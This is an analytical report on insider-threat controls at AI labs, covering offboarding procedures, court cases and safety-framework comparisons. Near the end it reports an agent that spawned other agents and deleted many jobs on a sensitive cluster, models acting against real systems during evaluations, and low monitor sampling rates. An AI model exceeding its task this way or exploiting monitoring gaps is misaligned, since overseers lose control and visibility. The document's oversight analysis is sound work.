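
Both controls let each organization choose its own deadline, so a company that allows itself a week can satisfy PS-4 while a dismissed engineer's account works for six more days. Readers can't tell much about how quickly a company ends access from a statement that it follows NIST's controls, unless the statement includes the time limit.

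An account left active after an employee leaves can expose a company even if the former employee does nothing wrong. In February 2024, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and a partner organization published an advisory about a break-in at a state government body. An outside attacker had entered through its VPN, a private connection for remote staff, using a former employee's administrator account that was still active. The password had probably leaked in an earlier breach. The attacker then found a second administrator's credentials on a server that the first account could access. Neither account required a second proof of identity.

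Current employees might notice strange activity on their own accounts or receive a warning about a new login. Nobody is likely to notice these signs on a departed employee's account, which is a good reason to disable a trusted colleague's account as quickly as anyone else's.

### The procedure for resignations and dismissals

The same steps apply whether someone resigns or is dismissed, but the timing differs. The times below are reasonable targets for a company that holds model weights, but they don't come from NIST.

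| Step | Resignation with two weeks' notice | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List what the person owns or can read | Within a day of the notice | Before the meeting, with as few people involved as possible |
| 2. Transfer or stop jobs and model instances | During the notice period | Prepare beforehand, finish within an hour of the cut-off |
| 3. Disable the login and end sessions | At the agreed hour on the last day | As the meeting starts |
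| 4. Delete keys | Within the next 15 minutes | Within the next 15 minutes |
| 5. Change shared secrets | Within a day | Within an hour for production and weights, within a day for the rest |
| 6. Recover devices | Before the person leaves the building | At the meeting, or by courier the same day after a remote lock |
| 7. Test that access fails | Within an hour of the cut-off | As soon as the keys are gone |
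| 8. Review the logs | After 30 days | The next morning and after 30 days |

The list of access to end when an employee leaves should include every password and key the employee has read, because they may have kept a copy. If the company keeps its passwords and keys in a central store, the store's log shows which ones the employee opened. The registry of model instances shows which running models are registered under the employee's name.

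The company should deal with a departing engineer's jobs early in the process, because disabling her account can break them. A training run that uses her own identity may continue for hours after she leaves, then fail when it can't renew its credential. A job that uses a service account won't fail this way, but it can run for months with no owner. The new owner should check what a job does before accepting it, especially if it deletes files or starts other jobs on a schedule. If nobody will take over a model instance, the company should stop it.

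The team should end the departing employee's sessions before deleting keys, because someone with an open session can create a new key after the team has deleted the old ones. When it has finished, the team should list the keys again, including those of every service account the employee could use, to check for new ones.

Shared secrets usually take the longest to change. Suppose a departing engineer could read 60 secrets. Software changes 40 of them in minutes, but the other 20 take an engineer half an hour each, or 10 hours altogether. If every departure took that long, a company with 3,000 employees, of whom 15% leave each year, would need 4,500 hours a year, the work of two or three people. Staff will start to skip secrets that look unimportant. That time is better spent replacing shared secrets with individual credentials, which the company can cancel without affecting anyone else.

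The company should withdraw a departing employee's access to model weights on the first day of the notice period, unless the handover requires that access, and let them keep email and ordinary tools until the last day. Some people will find the early loss of access insulting. If employees expect to lose all their access as soon as they resign, they will also give less notice, and the company will have less time to transfer their work.

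When a company dismisses an employee, it should cut off their access as the dismissal meeting starts. If it does this an hour earlier, the employee learns about the dismissal from an error message, and if it waits until afterwards, an angry person has full permissions for several minutes. The company should use a tested script so that nobody has to revoke access to each system by hand during the meeting.

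Testing whether offboarding has ended a person's access is awkward because the team doesn't have the person's password, and shouldn't. The team can instead create a test account with the same role as a real engineer, sign it in on a laptop, issue it an API key and an SSH key, and then offboard it. If the laptop can still open the file store an hour later, the procedure has a fault that affects real departures too. When a real employee leaves, the team can also try any of their keys it has on record and check what the returned laptop can still open before erasing it.

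The review after 30 days looks for logins, key use and running jobs connected to the former employee. The company has to keep storage-read logs for longer than Google Cloud's default 30 days, or it will lose the first entries just as the review begins. A program should also compare all active credentials with the staff directory every week. This weekly check would have given Cisco about 20 chances to find Ramesh's key.

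### The Akhter brothers

On February 18, 2025, a Washington company that hosted data for US government agencies dismissed twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter during an online meeting. The company had discovered that Sohaib had a felony conviction, according to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*. Both brothers had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015.

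The company cut off Sohaib's access in time, but not his brother Muneeb's. It disabled Sohaib's Windows account at about 4:50 pm, as it dismissed him, and had deactivated his VPN connection by the time he tried to get in at 4:55. That same minute, Muneeb told Sohaib that he himself was still connected. These times are the prosecutors' account, from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026).

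A minute later, Muneeb blocked other users from one agency's database and deleted it. By 5:52, he had deleted about 96 databases, including one that the Department of Homeland Security used in its daily work. That is one every 35 seconds on average. If the company had noticed its mistake and cut him off at 5:00, he would have deleted about seven at that rate. (The department's announcement after the trial spread the deletions over several hours.)

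In *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*, Sims names the company as Opexus and reports that it forgot about Muneeb. He was still connected either because nobody had disabled his account or because disabling it hadn't ended his open session. The indictment doesn't specify which. In either case, a single script that disabled both brothers' accounts and ended all their sessions would have prevented the deletions. Opexus could also have required a second person to approve deleting a database, as Cisco could have for its servers.

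Cutting Muneeb's connection wouldn't have protected the files on his laptop. At 6:22 pm, he connected a USB drive to the company's machine and copied about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that handles complaints of discrimination at work. Three days later, someone reinstalled the operating systems on both brothers' company laptops, which destroyed evidence. A remote lock on February 18 could have made both the copying and the reinstallation much harder. If the employee is using the laptop for the dismissal meeting, locking it ends the call, so the company can restrict the machine to the call and lock it when the call finishes.

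According to the indictment, Muneeb also transferred about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network to his own computers, and he was still trying to get into victims' accounts in December 2025, almost ten months after his dismissal. Even perfect offboarding would not have disabled these passwords, because they belonged to members of the public. Once a company knows that a former employee may have copied customers' passwords, it has to make the customers choose new ones.

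Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on April 15, 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Sims reports that he later tried to withdraw the plea. Sohaib also signed a plea agreement but changed his mind partway through his hearing, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). On May 7, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The Justice Department lists a sentencing hearing for December 16, 2026, but doesn't say which brother it is for.

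### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees on July 10, 2026. The case concerns designs for consumer devices, not model weights, but it contains an unusually detailed dispute about offboarding. The details below are allegations from Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026).

Chang Liu, an engineer, left Apple for OpenAI on January 22, 2026. He didn't reply when Apple tried to arrange an exit interview and confirm he had returned his devices, and he kept at least one Apple laptop. Around February 9, he discovered he could still open Apple's network storage, which Apple blames on a previously unknown fault in how the system checked users. Over several weeks he downloaded dozens of confidential files. He also used the work computer of a colleague who was still at Apple.

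Apple says it normally disables access to this storage when an employee leaves, and that it fixed the fault quickly after discovering it. It also says it found no evidence in its logs that the few other people affected took anything.

OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) blames the access on Apple's poor handling of departures, which it says commonly leaves former employees with file access they don't want or even know about. OpenAI denies having or wanting Apple's trade secrets, and says Apple employees had asked Liu to help them find information.

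The messages OpenAI published show that a colleague was still copying Liu's work files the day after he left. The colleague told Liu he planned to finish before he clicked "the sad button in workday". Workday is personnel software, so the button probably recorded the departure. If it also triggered the closing of Liu's accounts, the slow file transfer kept them open. Liu's account on iCloud, Apple's online storage for individuals, stayed signed in on a laptop at Apple for about eight days, and he warned that messages about his new job might appear there.

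Colleagues kept sending him technical questions until March, when one person on a group message called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to leave it. A proper handover before he left would have made most of these questions unnecessary.

The messages support OpenAI's claim that Apple's staff were careless about Liu's departure, but they don't explain the downloads that Apple alleges. In them, Liu's former colleagues ask for explanations, contacts and the location of files; nobody asks him to download files for his own use. OpenAI also gives no figures to show that lingering access is common at Apple. But Apple has a reason to describe the fault as rare, because a company suing over trade secrets must show that it took reasonable steps to protect them.

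Both companies could be right, since Apple may have left the access open and Liu may have misused it. If Apple's dates are correct, it had 18 days after Liu left to find the fault before he did. Testing an old laptop that had already signed in might have revealed it, but checking that his account was closed probably wouldn't have.

Offboarding also can't depend on the departing employee's cooperation. When Liu didn't answer, Apple could have blocked the missing laptop from connecting and checked his access by hand. Apple also alleges that Tang Tan, now OpenAI's hardware chief, kept an internal document about its security procedures for departures, and that he and his colleagues showed it to recruits who hadn't yet resigned. Whether or not that is true, departing managers will know the procedure, so it has to work even when the person leaving knows it.

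Apple asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continues, according to Reuters' *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). At a hearing on October 14, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant one, which is a bad sign for OpenAI but not a finding that Apple's allegations are true. OpenAI then agreed not to use the trade secrets Apple says its former employees took, and to collect forensic images (exact copies) of 14 employees' devices. The judge can enforce the agreement, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*.

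Hours before the hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation, saying that a former employee who had returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred highly confidential files to personal accounts. Apple replied that it has policies to prevent the use of former employers' confidential information.

### What the labs have published

If they work as described, Anthropic's and OpenAI's expiring permissions and Google DeepMind's continuous access reviews would shorten a former employee's access to weights even if someone forgot an offboarding step. A key to the weights should then be much less likely to keep working for five months, as Ramesh's AWS key apparently did.

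But these are general rules about access, and an outsider can't tell from them how quickly a lab ends a dismissed engineer's sessions, whether it changes the shared secrets she knew, or what it does if she keeps her laptop. They also don't specify what happens when a technician leaves a cloud company that hosts the lab's models. The lab doesn't employ that person and may not hear about the departure unless its contract requires the host to report it.

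A lab could publish its time limit for ending access after a dismissal and how often it missed that limit in the past year. This wouldn't help an attacker much. OpenAI has more reason than most to do this because it has publicly criticized another company's offboarding.

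## Detecting material taken before a departure

Ending an employee's access on the last day does not affect files the person copied months earlier, when they had permission to open them. To find those copies, a company has to review what the employee did while still trusted, and most of that activity will look like ordinary work. The best-documented case in the AI industry involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019.

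Ding took designs for chips and data centres, not model weights, so limits on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him. If each page took up half a megabyte, the roughly 14,000 pages he uploaded would pass through a 10 Mbit/s connection in about an hour and a half.

### What Ding took, and when

Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, and his job gave him access to the designs. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on May 21, 2022. The next month, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer. A year later he was running his own company in China, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about the job offer or his company.

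The count of stolen files rose as the investigation continued. The March 2024 indictment mentioned more than 500, and the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* (2025) raised this to more than 1,000. By the trial, prosecutors were alleging the theft of more than 1,200 documents, according to the news magazine The Wire China. More than 2,000 of the pages contained trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). The secrets covered Google's AI chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

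| Date | What Ding did | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Uploaded over 1,000 files | Logged the activity but didn't notice the theft |
| December 2, 2023 | Uploaded more files to a second personal account | Detected the uploads |
| December 8 | Said he wasn't leaving, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything | Closed the case |
| December 14 | Booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7 | Didn't know |
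| December 26 | Resigned, with January 5 as his last day | Left his access in place |
| About December 29 | Deleted thousands of files from his work laptop | Received an outside tip, cut off his access and found the earlier uploads |
| January 4, 2024 | Handed over his laptop and phone | Referred the case to the FBI the next day |

Ding resigned 19 months after his first upload and almost eight months after the last of the main series, so even perfect offboarding on January 5 would not have affected those uploads.

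### How Google missed it

Google had most of the safeguards a security consultant would recommend. According to the indictment, it restricted the designs to staff whose work related to them, logged transfers to outside storage, and compared employees' badge swipes with the network locations of their computers.

Ding was one of the staff who needed the designs, so the restriction didn't stop him. The monitoring software recognized Google's documents by details such as authors' names and folders. It failed because Ding copied the material in a form that removed those details, as Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, explained at the trial.

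The software also records six million uploads and downloads a day. If the volume was similar in 2022, Ding's 1,200 documents were about one in every 1.7 million events. But volume only partly explains why Google missed them. He uploaded 129 files on the first day without anyone noticing, while in December 2023 Google caught an upload of 66. Some of those 66 contained information about Google employees, which made the security team suspect that he planned to recruit colleagues. Counting the files each person sends to personal accounts, regardless of content, would have had a better chance of catching the first day's uploads.

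Badge records also failed to show Ding's absence, because he gave his badge to an intern, who swiped it at the office while he was in China. His laptop's network address should have shown that he was not there, but Google did not flag the mismatch, The Wire China reported. The intern testified that colleagues commonly swiped badges for each other after Google began requiring office attendance, so an alert for such mismatches would also have flagged many employees who were not stealing anything.

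Google closed its December 8 inquiry too quickly. Ding took the investigator's video call from China and said he wasn't looking for another job. Three weeks later, Google searched his older network activity and found the uploads. The same search on December 8 would probably have found them while he was still denying everything. The Justice Department says he downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, so he did it after signing a statement that he had no copies.

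Someone outside Google finally exposed him by reporting that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investors' event in Beijing. Google suspended his network access within about an hour, but it didn't lock his laptop until the next morning, half an hour after he began deleting files. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". That is a fair description of the December inquiry, but a little harsh on the people who missed one upload in 1.7 million.

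### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

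On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Prosecutors had asked for almost six years, according to Atkins (2026) in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. The sentence was still well above the standard range, which NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives as zero to six months.

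Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

His lawyers had argued that the files were personal notes. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent them to anyone or opened them after uploading them. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but a "systematic, brazen effort" at sentencing, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The first description is more worrying for security teams, because a feeble theft went unnoticed for 19 months at a company with Google's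 resources.

### xAI's allegations against Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on August 28, 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of stealing trade secrets, breaking his confidentiality agreement and a certificate connected with his departure, violating California's computer-access law, and fraud.

xAI alleges that Li took secrets about Grok, its AI model, to bring to OpenAI, and that he quit three days after selling about $7 million of company shares. It also says he admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). These claims remain allegations. The suit and an FBI investigation were both still under way in June 2026, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

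If xAI's account is right, the share sale gave the company at most three days' warning. A company that monitored employees only during their notice periods would have been too late in Ding's case, and Li may not have had a notice period.

### How the measures compare

There is little public evidence on how often any of these measures prevents a theft. Most of what outsiders know comes from court cases, which overrepresent failures because a company that stops an employee from copying files has no reason to sue.

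| Measure | What happened, or would have happened, with Ding | Ordinary activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on unusual transfers | Caught 66 files in December 2023 after missing over 1,000 | Backups, a new laptop, a new project |
| Review of past activity at notice | Found the earlier uploads as soon as Google looked | Saving payslips and personal notes, preparing a handover |
| Earlier removal of sensitive access | Would have blocked his last searches, but not the main uploads | Doesn't depend on telling them apart |
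| Compartmented projects | Left him free to copy designs he worked on | Helping another team, curiosity |
| Paid leave before a new job | Wouldn't have recovered any files | Doesn't depend on telling them apart |
| Exit interview and signed statement | He lied in a similar interview and signed a false statement | Honest people give the same answers |

Alerts catch a theft only if it produces an unusual event, and AI tools make that less likely. Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI*, a law firm's note to clients, warns that an employee can learn a secret from the company's own AI assistant over many innocent-looking conversations, without opening or moving a file. The firm gives no figures for how often this happens, and it sells help with trade secret disputes. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is another reason to stop an assistant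 from reading documents its user doesn't need.

**A review at notice** is the most useful measure for finding earlier copying. It covers few people, so an investigator can spend hours on each. Suppose 450 of a company's 3,000 employees leave in a year, and nine of them have taken something sensitive. Suppose also that the reviews find six of the nine and flag 10% of the others, or 44 people. About one in eight of the people flagged has taken something, compared with fewer than one in 100 of the alerts from the agent monitor described earlier. At four hours per departure, the reviews take 1,800 hours a year, roughly one full-time job.

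But 44 innocent people also have to explain themselves, usually because they saved family photos or a copy of their contract. The first person to speak with them should ask what the files were and shouldn't already assume the answer.

The review also has to go back far enough. A 400-day log on the day Ding resigned would have started on November 21, 2022, and missed nearly 600 documents he uploaded between May and July of that year. Companies should therefore keep records of transfers to outside storage for at least three years. At half a kilobyte per event, even Google's six million events a day would take up only about 3.3 terabytes over three years.

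Quinn Emanuel recommends checking the logs before an employee knows about an investigation, because some of the evidence may be stored on an outside AI service where the employee can delete it. A routine review that starts automatically on the day the employee resigns largely achieves this.

In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk recommend monitoring valuable employees more closely even before they resign, if they are selling shares, interviewing elsewhere or showing other signs of leaving. Li's alleged share sale would have been a reason for closer monitoring under this advice. However, AI companies often arrange for many employees to sell at once. If 600 people sell in one week and three of them are planning a theft, the company would be watching 199 innocent people for every thief. It also can't easily learn about interviews without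 prying into private conversations. A share sale is a reasonable basis for checking an employee's transfer records, but not for reading their messages.

A company that removes access to sensitive material when an employee gives notice doesn't have to guess the employee's intentions. Two days after Ding resigned, Google's logs recorded him trying to open a series of internal documents, and the system denied him access to only some of them.

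**Compartmented projects** limit what each employee can learn. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security with a practice called "information tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was also in the project's "tent" before discussing the project in shared parts of the office. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that this prevented a leak. The practice should limit what people outside the tent can take with them, but the departing researcher who knows the most will usually have been inside it.

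*AI Security Priorities* also recommends vetting people who get access to sensitive AI capabilities. Vetting at hiring would probably have cleared Ding, who first contacted a recruiter in China in August 2020, more than a year after he joined Google. Companies would have to repeat the checks during employment, and employees would reasonably ask what the checks cover.

**Paid leave**, often called garden leave, keeps a departing employee away from both the old job and the new one while their knowledge goes out of date. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind paid some British staff not to join competitors for up to a year. If a researcher's confidential knowledge lost half its value every six months, a quarter would be left after a year, but nobody has published a measurement of the real rate. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that bar people from working for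 a competitor, so paid leave is least available where most of the big American labs are. It also relies on employees being honest about other work, and Ding was helping Rongshu raise money while still on Google's payroll.

**Exit interviews** cost little and catch honest mistakes, such as an old work folder on a home computer, but they are unlikely to catch someone who lies. A signed statement can still help in court, and xAI's claim against Li relies partly on the certificate connected with his departure. The interviewer should ask which personal accounts and devices the employee has used for work, because the company can compare the answer with its logs. This is more useful than asking whether the employee still has confidential files, which is easy to deny.

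Large AI companies should prioritize reviewing every departure and removing access to sensitive material when an employee gives notice. Neither measure costs much or depends on predicting who might steal. Tents, which restrict a project to approved staff, make sense for a few unreleased projects but would slow research badly if every project had one.

### What people remember

In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether confidentiality requirements applied to a Google system they were discussing. Ding replied that they covered the documents but no longer covered a person's knowledge once that person had left the job. He was partly right, because a former employee may use general skills and experience. A memorized trade secret is still protected, but it is very hard to prove that someone used one from memory.

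xAI's separate suit against OpenAI shows how reluctant a court can be to interfere with ordinary hiring. The company accused OpenAI of recruiting its engineers to obtain its secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for the second time in June 2026. She considered it routine for an employer to ask candidates about past projects, and feared that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they did so, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. xAI has appealed, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

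A researcher can easily remember that one training method worked and that six months spent on three others were wasted. That knowledge may be more valuable to a competitor than a folder of documents. No security team can take it back, although compartmentalizing work reduces how much each person knows, and paid leave delays their use of it.

### Legal limits on watching employees

European employers have less freedom to monitor staff than American ones. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose company had read his private messages on a work account. The court considered whether the employer had told him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. German works councils, which represent employees, have a say when employers introduce technology that can monitor staff.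 American employers can generally monitor their own equipment, although New York requires them to give new employees written notice.

A lab with offices in San Francisco, London and Munich therefore can't simply apply its Californian rules everywhere. The review described above is easier to defend than general surveillance because it happens at a predictable time, applies to everyone and starts with file names, sizes and destinations. As with stored prompts, investigators should open the files only for a specific case.

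The company must also avoid choosing whom to watch by nationality. After Ding's case, managers could be tempted to single out Chinese colleagues, which would be unlawful discrimination in the United States and would miss thieves from everywhere else. The US government's China Initiative, which the Biden administration ended in 2022, led to mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. Uploads to personal accounts and unusual access requests are better reasons to look at someone, because they concern what the person did.

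### Employees who report safety concerns

An engineer who thinks her company has hidden a dangerous test result may open documents outside her current project, save copies, call a lawyer and resign. Her actions could look very much like theft in the logs. If employees expect the security team to treat her as a thief, many will keep quiet about similar concerns.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Employees were also barred from mentioning that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he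 was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

That July, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Such a clause can work without being enforced, since a person who stands to lose most of their savings will probably not risk breaking it.

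California's SB 53, which imposes safety duties on developers of advanced AI, has protected some of these employees since January 2026. It forbids developers to punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of SB 53, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

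The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower provisions is that they protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who comes across a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality, but a dangerous decision can be legal. SB 53's provisions also don't protect someone who goes to a journalist.

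Federal law also protects people from trade-secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. According to Quinn Emanuel, an employer that omits notice of this immunity from its confidentiality agreements can't collect extra damages or legal fees from an employee it later sues.

A company can protect its secrets without frightening employees who report concerns. If a review finds that a departing employee sent files to a regulator or a lawyer, the response should be decided by lawyers who don't report to the employee's managers, before those managers see the finding. The internal reporting channel should also let staff identify a document by name and location, so that an investigator can retrieve it from the company's storage. Staff would then have much less reason to take a copy home.

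## Judging whether the controls work

Customers and regulators rarely see an AI company's access logs or firewall rules, so they mostly rely on what the company publishes about its controls. Those documents are much more useful if readers know which attackers each promise covers and whether anyone outside the company has checked it.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, the American research organization RAND published a report on protecting model weights that gave the industry a common scale of five security levels. Each level is defined by the attacker that a company at that level should be able to stop.

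| Level | Attacker it should stop | RAND's rough guide to the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
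| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The steps between security levels are very uneven. An SL5 attacker has 100 times the budget of an SL4 attacker. In 2024, RAND thought that no company could yet stop an SL5 attacker, and that none was likely to without help from national security agencies.

A security level applies only to a particular copy of the weights. If a lab keeps a checkpoint at SL3 in its own cluster and at SL2 with a cloud company, a thief will target the cloud copy. An outsider should therefore ask for the lowest level at which the lab stores a model. It also helps to ask whom the company counts as an insider, since the dispute over cloud companies' staff showed how much can depend on that definition.

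### What five companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. SL4 appears only among the industry recommendations, which are not promises by Anthropic, and is recommended for models that could help develop new biological weapons or automate AI research. Protection against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive, also appears only among these recommendations.

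The earlier policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place. As Williams and Freund explain, the company now argues that some of those commitments only make sense if other companies match them. That may be right about the risk to the world, because a lab that pauses alone could fall behind less careful ones, but the change leaves outsiders with less to hold Anthropic to.

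*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page document, notes that sophisticated insiders and states using new kinds of attack remain out of scope. Anthropic says openly that no leading AI developer, itself included, can stop them. It lists ten security controls but redacts its caveats on six, without identifying which six. This is reasonable, since the caveats could help a thief, but readers can't tell whether a given control has a known weakness.

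Anthropic has also set public deadlines in its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027, so it could meet this target without completing the hardest ones. By January 1, 2027, it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to check them for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

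In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Google presented these as levels for the whole field and said its own adoption might depend on what others did. In version 3.1, it added measures against insiders for the misuse risks.

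OpenAI's April 2025 framework grouped controls by type, such as access management and independent audits, and did not set a RAND security level. In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft promised to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, which is close to RAND's description of SL3. In its own framework from the same month, Meta promised to restrict access to its riskiest models and to prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, wording that would let it decline almost any expensive measure.

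| Company | Are sophisticated insiders in scope? | Are states in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Only broad attacks that don't target Anthropic specifically |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, at the levels it recommends for AI-research risks | At SL4, for models that could automate AI research |
| OpenAI | Not defined by attacker | Not defined by attacker |
| Microsoft | "Insider threats", without Anthropic's distinction between basic and sophisticated | Not in its standard for high-risk models |
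| Meta | Not defined by attacker | Not defined by attacker |

Anthropic looks worst in the second column mainly because it said which insiders could defeat its controls. A company that promises to stop "insider threats" without saying which ones may have the same controls. The OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta documents date from early 2025, so anyone relying on them should check for newer versions.

### How the frameworks scored

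*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the low scores can't all be due to unrealistic criteria.

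Stelling and colleagues treat containment as part of risk treatment, and define it as the security controls that prevent people from stealing a model or the model from copying itself out. The median score for risk treatment was 21%, and the best practices combined would have scored 54%. The category also includes safeguards against misuse, so a company's score may not reflect how well it protects its weights. Measures against loss of control were especially limited, and most companies described research they hoped to do.

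Independent checking was even less common. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

These scores are for documents, so they depend on how detailed a company's framework is, not on how good its security is or whether its engineers follow the framework. The scoring also involved judgement, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The scores are still a good guide to how much a company has publicly committed to, which matters because outsiders can't hold it to anything else.

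### What a company's own report can reveal

A detailed risk report is better evidence than a framework, especially when it includes embarrassing facts. The August report has several.

Anthropic disclosed that one monitor of its internal AI use, which has access to both prompts and answers, checked 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools, and 0.02% of the rest. If the monitor samples requests independently, a session of 100 requests in the 0.2% category has an 82% chance of never being checked by it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all happened in that category. A company that says it "monitors internal use" could mean any of these percentages, so outsiders should ask for the percentage.

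In another incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since expanded its monitoring to most other internal use of its leading agents. On August 31, the company was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

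In the most instructive failure, contractors who rated Claude's answers had 133 million chats with it without the filters that block dangerous biological requests, from May 2025 to April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so reviewers saw no flags and had no reason to worry. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. That is reassuring about the contractors, but for almost a year reviewers could not infer anything from the lack of flags.

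Outsiders also have to ask how a company discovered a problem. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic about cases in which its models had acted against real systems during evaluations. Anthropic says the earliest case was in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. The company began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught these incidents, a conclusion that is harsh but hard to rebut from the dates.

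### Who checks the report

Anthropic plans to have outsiders review its risk reports, but it has to commission a full review only when a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, can also ask for a review. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it may publish its disagreements as long as it doesn't reveal confidential information.

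At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report, so many people could object if the public version were seriously misleading, though doing so would take courage.

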